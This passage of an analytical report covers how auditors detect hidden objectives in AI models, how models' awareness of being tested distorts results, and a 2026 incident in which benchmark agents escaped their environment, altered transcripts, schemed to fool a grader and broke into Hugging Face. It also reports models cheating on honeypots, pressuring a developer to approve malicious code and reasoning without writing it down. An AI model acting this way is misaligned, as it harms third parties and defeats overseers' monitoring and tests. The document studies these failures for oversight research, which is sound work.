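The comparison partly measures how much work went into making each tool easy to use, which makes the external methods' lead harder to interpret. Text completion was no better than chat when the investigator had to write its own passages, and became the best tool only when a second AI wrote them. Sheshadri and colleagues also put considerable work into filtering the output of their internal tools, but their investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of those tools.

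Internal tools are still improving, though not steadily. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce false claims in the translations and to combine activations from several layers. The translations scored better on all their tests early in training, but longer training could make them worse for some auditing tasks. A developer who chose the version that best reconstructed the activations might therefore not get the best one for finding hidden objectives.

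### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

Researchers often plant an objective by briefly training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave an unusually clear trace in its activations. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues reported that internal tools were very good at finding the secret word. They later realised that their training had biased the models' activations towards the secret. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the internal tools were largely ineffective when investigators asked for the word directly.

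In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to train 61 models to have harmless habits. There were three habits, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of models that had the habits. An investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the right habit 41.1% of the time for the original models but only 16.3% of the time for the imitators.

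Mixing in unrelated training data did not reliably make the habits harder to find, although it had seemed to solve the problem for the secret word. Across eight comparisons, the habits became harder to find in two, easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. Building the habit into the model's normal training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to detect. The internal tools worked best when researchers could compare a model with a version from before it learned the habit, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have. These were small models with harmless habits, so the exact figures may not apply to a large agent that hides its errors.

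Planting a hidden objective can also distort the results by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined some of the *Pando* models and found that training them to answer only "yes" or "no" had made them worse at ordinary conversation. Questioning looks less effective on a model that can barely explain itself than it would on a normal one. The damage can affect internal tools too. After Wang and colleagues retrained the *Pando* models more gently, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that had regained the most general ability. The medical models showed no consistent pattern. One internal tool revealed more about the models with a racial bias when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about those with a gender bias when they had kept more of their conversational ability.

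An objective that arises by accident might be easier to find by questioning, because ordinary training may not also teach the model to deny it. The *AuditBench* models often confessed when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. But a capable model might work out for itself that it should keep quiet, and an objective that developed gradually could be spread more widely through the network than a planted one.

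The censored Chinese models are a more realistic test because the researchers did not create the behaviour they were trying to detect. Simple questioning and probes both worked on them, which is encouraging. But their developers trained them to censor, so they don't show what an accidental objective looks like. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which leaves out topics on which a model never does.

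A company that tests its tools on planted concealment could therefore misjudge how well they detect real concealment. The probe in the earlier example fired for 60% of concealing agents and 5% of innocent ones, so an alarm multiplied the odds of concealment by 12. Suppose the company had measured the 60% on agents it had trained to hide errors. If detection fell by as much for real concealment as it did for the imitators, the probe would fire for only about 24% of concealing agents, and an alarm would multiply the odds by about 5. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each behaviour by several methods and testing the tools on all the resulting models. The company would then learn how much the detection rate varies with the training method, but not whether the rate for real concealment falls within that range, or where.

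## What external tests show when a model knows it may be under test

Auditing games, like most external tests, rely on a model behaving the same way for investigators as it does for everyone else. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and could then pass with the same results as an honest model. How much this weakens external measurement in practice depends on how often models suspect they are being tested and whether that changes their behaviour.

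cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, keeps these two things apart. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Evaluation invariance means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks so. A model can have both, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, permits awareness but encourages invariance.

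Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share a of its test runs. It deletes incriminating logs at rate s when it is suspicious and at rate u when it is not. Then

deletion rate in the test = a·s + (1 − a)·u

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of test runs, and shows the behaviour being measured in 2% of those runs and 30% of the rest. The measured rate is then about 3%. If the agent never suspects a test in ordinary use, its real rate is 30%, about ten times the measured one. But if the agent shows the behaviour 30% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, the measured rate is correct however often it is suspicious. Investigators who know only how often the agent suspects a test therefore can't tell how far to trust the result.

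### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the precise purpose of alignment tests from their transcripts.

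Asking a model whether it is being tested puts the idea into its context, so the answer shows that the model can recognise a test, not that it would have thought of one unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both could tell tests from deployment when asked.

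Researchers can instead read the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing. This captures unprompted suspicion only if the model writes it down, and newer models can do more without writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Noticing that a server looks fake takes much less work than solving a competition problem, so a model may be able to do it without writing anything down.

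The third method is a probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied one to six open models, using a design from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by Hua and colleagues. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations h at the last token gives a direction:

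v = average of (h_real − h_test)

The probe's reading for a new prompt is how far the model's activations lie along v, and a low reading suggests a test. At each model's best layer, these readings separated real users' conversations from honesty-benchmark questions with a score above 0.7 on the same scale as before. At some other layers, they did worse than guessing. A low reading may also mean only that the prompt resembles a benchmark question, whether or not the model suspects a test.

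The methods often disagree. Heidari and colleagues had another model grade 3,000 replies from each of the six models for signs of awareness, from 0 for none to 3 for changing strategy because of it. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. Across prompts, the correlation between these grades and the probe's readings never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and was mostly no stronger than the correlation with a random direction. With so few grades above zero, there was little for the probe to predict, but the result does not support substituting one measure for the other. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) makes a similar point in its title, also from evidence on open models.

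In larger models, activations tend to show more suspicion of being tested than the text does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found voiced awareness 0.8% of the time and unvoiced awareness 6.5% of the time. Another Anthropic analysis used natural language autoencoders and found signs of awareness 16% of the time in a case where the model never mentioned a test.

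The number of times a model says it may be under test can also rise for unrelated reasons. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about testing than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the company attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

### How often recent models suspect a test

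*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's ability to detect tests increases with its size, following a power law. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

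*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports the highest rate. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This includes every case in which the model raised the possibility, whatever it concluded, and a careful model might raise it often. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

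In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 and based partly on interviews with researchers, UK AISI warned that many properties that overseers rely on in AI systems were likely to weaken. By December, Taylor and colleagues were reporting that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that suspicion of being tested appears more often in the model's output than in that of other recent Claude models. It also reports that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

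Anthropic also has an internal measure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse. The objection is fair, because the judge is interpreting a transcript and has not tested what the model would have done without the suspicion.

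### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough to show whether suspicion changes its behaviour. A clumsy scenario may both arouse suspicion and give the model less reason to misbehave, so the model could behave better when suspicious even if suspicion had no effect. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers have to change what the model believes about being tested while keeping the task the same.

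They have done this by editing the model's reasoning and by adding a line to its instructions.

| Model | Change | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Remove reasoning about a possible test | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Insert such reasoning | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | State that the task is part of a benchmark of agent behaviour | Cheating | 34% | 7% |
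| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | Cheating | 57% | 53% |

Apollo Research and OpenAI inserted a thought about being tested into o3's reasoning. This made the model behave better, but it still acted covertly in almost a fifth of those runs.

The Fable results come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) by peralice, who calls the work very tentative. It used one honeypot, a task built to offer an easy way to cheat, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with an accidental flaw, and peralice thinks it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. It may therefore do well on honeypots partly because it recognises them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*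 (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so these results are also relevant to the model with the 96% rate.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective had a large effect. Its success rate moved in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the objective.

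The two findings may be compatible, because a model that knows it is in a test still has to work out what would count as doing well. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test and also revealed that the test measured behaviour, which is close to stating the objective.

For the company with the deleted audit log, a test can therefore make an honest agent look dishonest. An agent that thinks the exercise measures how much disk space it can free might delete logs it would normally keep. The company's comparison partly guards against this mistake, because such an agent would delete logs just as readily when they did not record its error.

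Suspecting a test can also make a model more likely to behave dangerously. In the UK AI Security Institute's security test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

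The model's answers and its reasoning therefore conflicted, and neither reliably showed what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that attacks people on such poor grounds is dangerous whether or not the argument is sincere.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Under either explanation, the models would behave well in any test they recognise, so more tests of that kind would not resolve the disagreement.

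### Suppressing the suspicion from inside

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to remove the suspicion and leave the test unchanged. They add a multiple of the direction v at one or more layers as the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

A positive α pushes the activations towards those the model has when told it is talking to a real user. The researchers then measure behaviour as usual, so the test is still external, but it requires access to the model's internals.

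To check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they knew, Hua and colleagues trained a language model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made the model write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. They had computed the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not need examples of the hidden behaviour. But type hints are harmless and the researchers had trained the habit into the model, so the experiment does not show that steering would expose a motive the model had reason to protect.

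Anthropic has used steering to suppress its own models' internal representations of being tested. In an audit described in Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2025 system card, this made the model misbehave more often. Apollo Research notes that the same intervention also increased some forms of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In Claude Opus 4.7, it increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

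A rise shows that the original test missed something the model could do under altered conditions. It is weaker evidence that the model would do the same in real use because, as with patching, the altered activations may never occur there. Strong steering also causes obvious damage. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some strengths, and weaker steering might do subtler harm. A direction built from "real user" and "AI evaluator" could also encode how sceptical or careful to be, and a less careful agent will break more rules whether or not it believes it is being tested.

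A small rise is also ambiguous. The model's good behaviour may not have depended on suspicion, or the steering may not have removed the suspicion. To check whether it did, researchers need a separate measure, such as a translation of the activations into text, because adding v automatically raises the reading along v. Showing that a direction affects what a model says is not enough either. Heidari and colleagues made models talk more about testing by pushing towards the "evaluator" end, but pushing the other way did not consistently reduce such talk, which was already rare.

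The company can distinguish concealment from damage by steering the agent in both halves of its experiment. Suppose an agent has deleted no logs in either half. The table shows possible numbers of deletions in 100 runs of each kind.

| Condition | Log records the agent's error | Log does not record it |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0 |
| Push in a random direction of the same size | 1 | 1 |
| Push towards "real user", if the agent was hiding its errors | 24 | 3 |
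| Push towards "real user", if the push made it careless | 24 | 22 |

From the first column alone, the company would suspect concealment in both of the last two rows. The second column shows that an agent with 24 and 22 deletions has begun deleting indiscriminately, while an agent with 24 and 3 is responding to what the log records about it. The company would have learned this without interpreting any activations.

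Outside auditors usually can't run this experiment. Apollo Research proposes that when a developer steers its models during safety tests, external evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo tests models for AI developers and would gain from wider access, but its argument holds regardless, because an auditor without that access can't tell whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Internal readings can also become less reliable if training pressures a model to keep its suspicions from showing in them.

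### More realistic tests and records from real use

People who favour external measurement can reply that the problem lies in bad tests. If a test gives the model no clue that it is being tested, the model has to behave as it would anywhere else, and nobody needs to examine or alter its activations.

The UK AI Security Institute built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. It extends Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework. Souly and colleagues used such simulations to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. They also report that the models could not reliably tell the simulated sessions from records of real deployment.

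That is good evidence for those models and scenarios, but it may not hold as models improve. The tests have to improve as fast as the models' ability to recognise them, and the 96% rate appeared in tests by the same institute several months later. Some situations are also hard to simulate convincingly. A simulated server, for example, needs years of plausible files, and the agent can run any command to look for gaps. The most informative tests are often the least believable, because they combine a serious temptation with an unusually easy way to act on it.

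A company could instead start from a recorded session with a real user. The agent would take over just before the decision the company wants to test, and only what follows would be simulated. Everything the agent has read up to that point is genuine. The simulation still has to respond to each new command as the real server would, so this works better for a decision that takes one command than for a plan that takes hundreds.

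Records from real use don't depend on a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen needed them to measure the gap between tests and deployment, which OpenAI is starting to track. The original deletion of the audit log also happened in real use. But it is seldom possible to isolate a cause from such records. If the company compared past sessions, it might find that agents delete more logs after making errors only because those sessions were longer and left more clutter. An agent may also mistake real use for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it reasoned that the real people it was dealing with were simulated.

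The behaviourist's best option is probably to experiment during real use, as websites do when they show different pages to different visitors. The company could keep a complete copy of every audit log out of the agent's reach and, in a random half of live sessions, leave the agent's own errors out of the version it can see. This would allow a fair comparison between real sessions, but the company would have to accept that some agents will do real damage in the meantime. An agent that remembers overwriting a file might also notice that the log omits it, which would give it a reason to suspect a test only in the half of sessions where the visible log contains no errors for it to hide.

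## What the records showed about intent in the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Investigators later received an unusually full set of records, yet people still disagree about what the agents intended, or whether they intended anything.

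The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

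### What the investigators had to work with

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days on its premises examining the records. One was Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued a year earlier that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to persuade anyone. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

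The investigators first worked with about 80 transcripts and then with about 285, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They warned in a draft that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI then supplied the remaining transcripts. They discovered only with this larger set that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed all of these alterations. The alterations they found were all small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

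No team could have read all the transcripts. If they averaged 5 million tokens, one person reading full time would need more than 150 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had attached an innocent description to a malicious change, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

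### What the agents seemed to want

Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up their main message board they could work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for perfect scores, but they held back because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. The agents spent the following days trying to fool this grader, which did not exist, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

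An observer who saw only the agents' actions would struggle to understand why they broke into another company when they already had their answers, and might conclude that they wanted data or power. The agents' written reasoning reveals a false belief that explains what they did. Their actions also support this explanation, since an agent that wanted only the flag would have stopped once it had one.

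METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
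| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI's account puts more weight on solutions and describes the agents as looking for answers online. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both reasons (97 gave one and 89 gave the other). The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so the 60% figure is a weak basis for preferring either account.

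Some agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. One that later coordinated much of it hoped that other agents' old logs might contain something new. The agents' written reasons may also understate the influence of the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for several hours quickly joined in, although only 21 of the 100 classified agents mentioned helping others. An agent can follow others without writing that it is doing so. But the agents also shared a problem, so they may have joined for the same reason rather than because others did.

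A simple desire for a high score does not fully explain the agents' behaviour either. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to unofficial channels.

The evidence is stronger on what the agents knew. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found no agent that had decided it was allowed. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. These records would not fit two of the innocent explanations for the deleted audit log, a blunder and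 a misreading of the instructions.

The records are less clear on whether the agents meant to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, but the reasons they gave always concerned the automated grader. The searches found only rare and weak signs of hiding from humans, the clearest being misleading descriptions of malicious changes to Hugging Face's systems. METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

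### The model that nobody examined

Neither investigation reports any work on the main model's internal states. The outside investigators could not question the model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91 pages. He argues that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had tried to read it. His argument is partly fair, but he also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team saying that most existing techniques struggle with long agentic tasks, and he admits that his own probes detect concepts rather than intent.

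Locking the model away was a sensible response to the break-in, but it prevented both new behavioural experiments and internal inspection. Investigators could study what the agents had done and written, but they could not rerun the main model with one fact changed to see whether it still acted the same way.

### Whether the agents had goals of their own

The mathematician Timothy Gowers considers the incident proof that AI can have wants. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, explains that Gowers is referring only to outward behaviour that one can reasonably see as fulfilling aims acquired in training, whatever the system feels. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI's agency and intelligence are approaching dangerous levels. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further and described three successive "secret AI civilizations".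 The neuroscientist Anil Seth, cited in Marcus (2026), *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to Patel's language but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things.

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, accepts that it can be useful to ask what a model is trying to do, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. But he thinks the AI industry treats this as the only question worth asking and neglects what the designers were trying to make the model do. He argues that people tend to imagine a mind behind any fluent text, and that blaming that mind moves responsibility away from the company. He also rejects the opposite extreme, because a machine whose text runs code has acted in the world whether or not it has intent.

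Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigations focused on the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

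Much of OpenAI's own report supports these critics. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unofficial message board and also noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. The security tests resumed two days later, after some repairs, and agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe systems beyond the task's limits became more common over time.

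This helps explain where the agents' goals came from, but it does not show that they had none. Gowers's definition already refers to training. The records make it hard to believe that the agents' behaviour was aimless, because hundreds of them worked for days towards shared ends and changed their methods when something failed. Much of the dispute is about responsibility, and the critics are right that proof of what the agents wanted would not excuse the people who trained them, chose the test and restarted it. Describing the agents as rogue explains very little about those decisions. But the critics can make this argument without claiming that the agents acted aimlessly.

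There is still a factual disagreement about whether the agents' written reasoning reported states that guided them, or was the kind of text a model produces in such a setting while something else drove the actions. Salvaggio warns against treating a model's words as evidence of real beliefs. The records support a link between words and actions, because agents often wrote what they were about to do and then did it. That link is much easier to check for a stated plan than for the motive behind it.

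OpenAI has since found in preliminary tests that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. People chose those conditions, so the result fits Salvaggio's emphasis on design. It also counts against the idea that the agents had a fixed aim they would have pursued anywhere, but it does not show that they had no aim in the conditions they were actually in.

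### Evidence that could settle the dispute

More behavioural experiments could separate motives that are hard to tell apart in the transcripts. OpenAI could restore the main model in a sealed environment with a simulated Hugging Face, replay a recorded session up to the point where an agent joined the attack, and then change one fact.

| Change | Agent that wants to understand the grader | Agent that wants solutions | Agent that follows the group |
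|---|---|---|---|
| Give it the grader's code | Stops | Continues | Continues while others do |
| Show it that Hugging Face has no solutions | Continues | Stops | Continues while others do |
| Show it the others moving to a different project | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Most agents gave at least two reasons, so removing one might not change what they did. OpenAI would also have to remove the reasons in combination. If an agent continued regardless of what it learned about the grader, the solutions and the group, that would cast doubt on all three explanations and on the written reasoning that suggested them.

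The experiment should work even though the agents knew they were taking a benchmark, since they broke the rules anyway. But they would have to believe the simulated company was real, or their behaviour might show only what they were willing to do to a simulation.

Internal inspection could answer a narrower question about the original sessions, namely whether an agent's belief that a grader would read its transcript influenced its decision to join. With the weights and the full transcript up to that decision, OpenAI could recover the activations from just before the agent joined and look for the belief. It could then weaken the belief and see whether the agent became less likely to join. If the agent was just as likely to join, its statements about the grader would look more like a rationalisation. Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, so this would work only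 where the text leading up to the decision was intact.

Neither the agents' transcripts nor their activations would show who was responsible. Investigators need to find out what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, who let the tests resume, and why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. Those answers are in emails, staff records and testimony.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

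Almost every conclusion about the agents' motives rests on their written reasoning, which other research has found to be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, and so had probably used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%.

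The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's main model had also earned rewards for cheating during training, yet its agents wrote about cheating constantly.

The difference is probably due to how much work each kind of cheating takes. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it cannot plan several days of work with hundreds of other agents that way. Korbak and colleagues draw this distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with no new measurements. They add that on easier tasks overseers depend on a model's tendency to reason in writing, and that this tendency could be weakened by more training on results alone or by training that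 penalises what a model writes.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can do work that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview imply that the model mentioned its suspicion in only about 11% of the cases where it suspected it was being tested, if the voiced and unvoiced cases do not overlap.

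Even 40 minutes is short compared with a break-in that lasted days, so the agents almost had to put their overall plan in writing. A motive such as hiding something from people can be a single thought, so it may not appear there. Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of how the agents meant to proceed than of everything they hoped to achieve.

This matters most for the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive humans. If 130 of the 1,300 agents had aimed to do so, and each had a 25% chance of mentioning it, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, about 32 transcripts should contain a mention. A careful search would probably have found several clear cases. At a 2% rate, only two or three transcripts would contain one. If only five agents had the aim, there would be a 24% chance that none mentioned it, even at the 25% rate. These figures also assume that the agents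 were independent, but nearly all of them ran on the same model. If that model tended to leave this kind of motive unwritten, most of the agents would have left it out.

The agents wrote openly about cheating, which is some reason to trust their written reasoning. They tried to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read both. METR is not sure why, but raises one possibility: OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may have had little reason to hide it.

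Written reasoning may not remain a good guide to intent. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of that reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, and it is extending the monitoring to training and testing. If developers respond to alarms by penalising the runs that triggered them, training could favour models that break the rules without writing about it. Transcripts from the next incident might then show fewer bad motives even if the agents had just as many.
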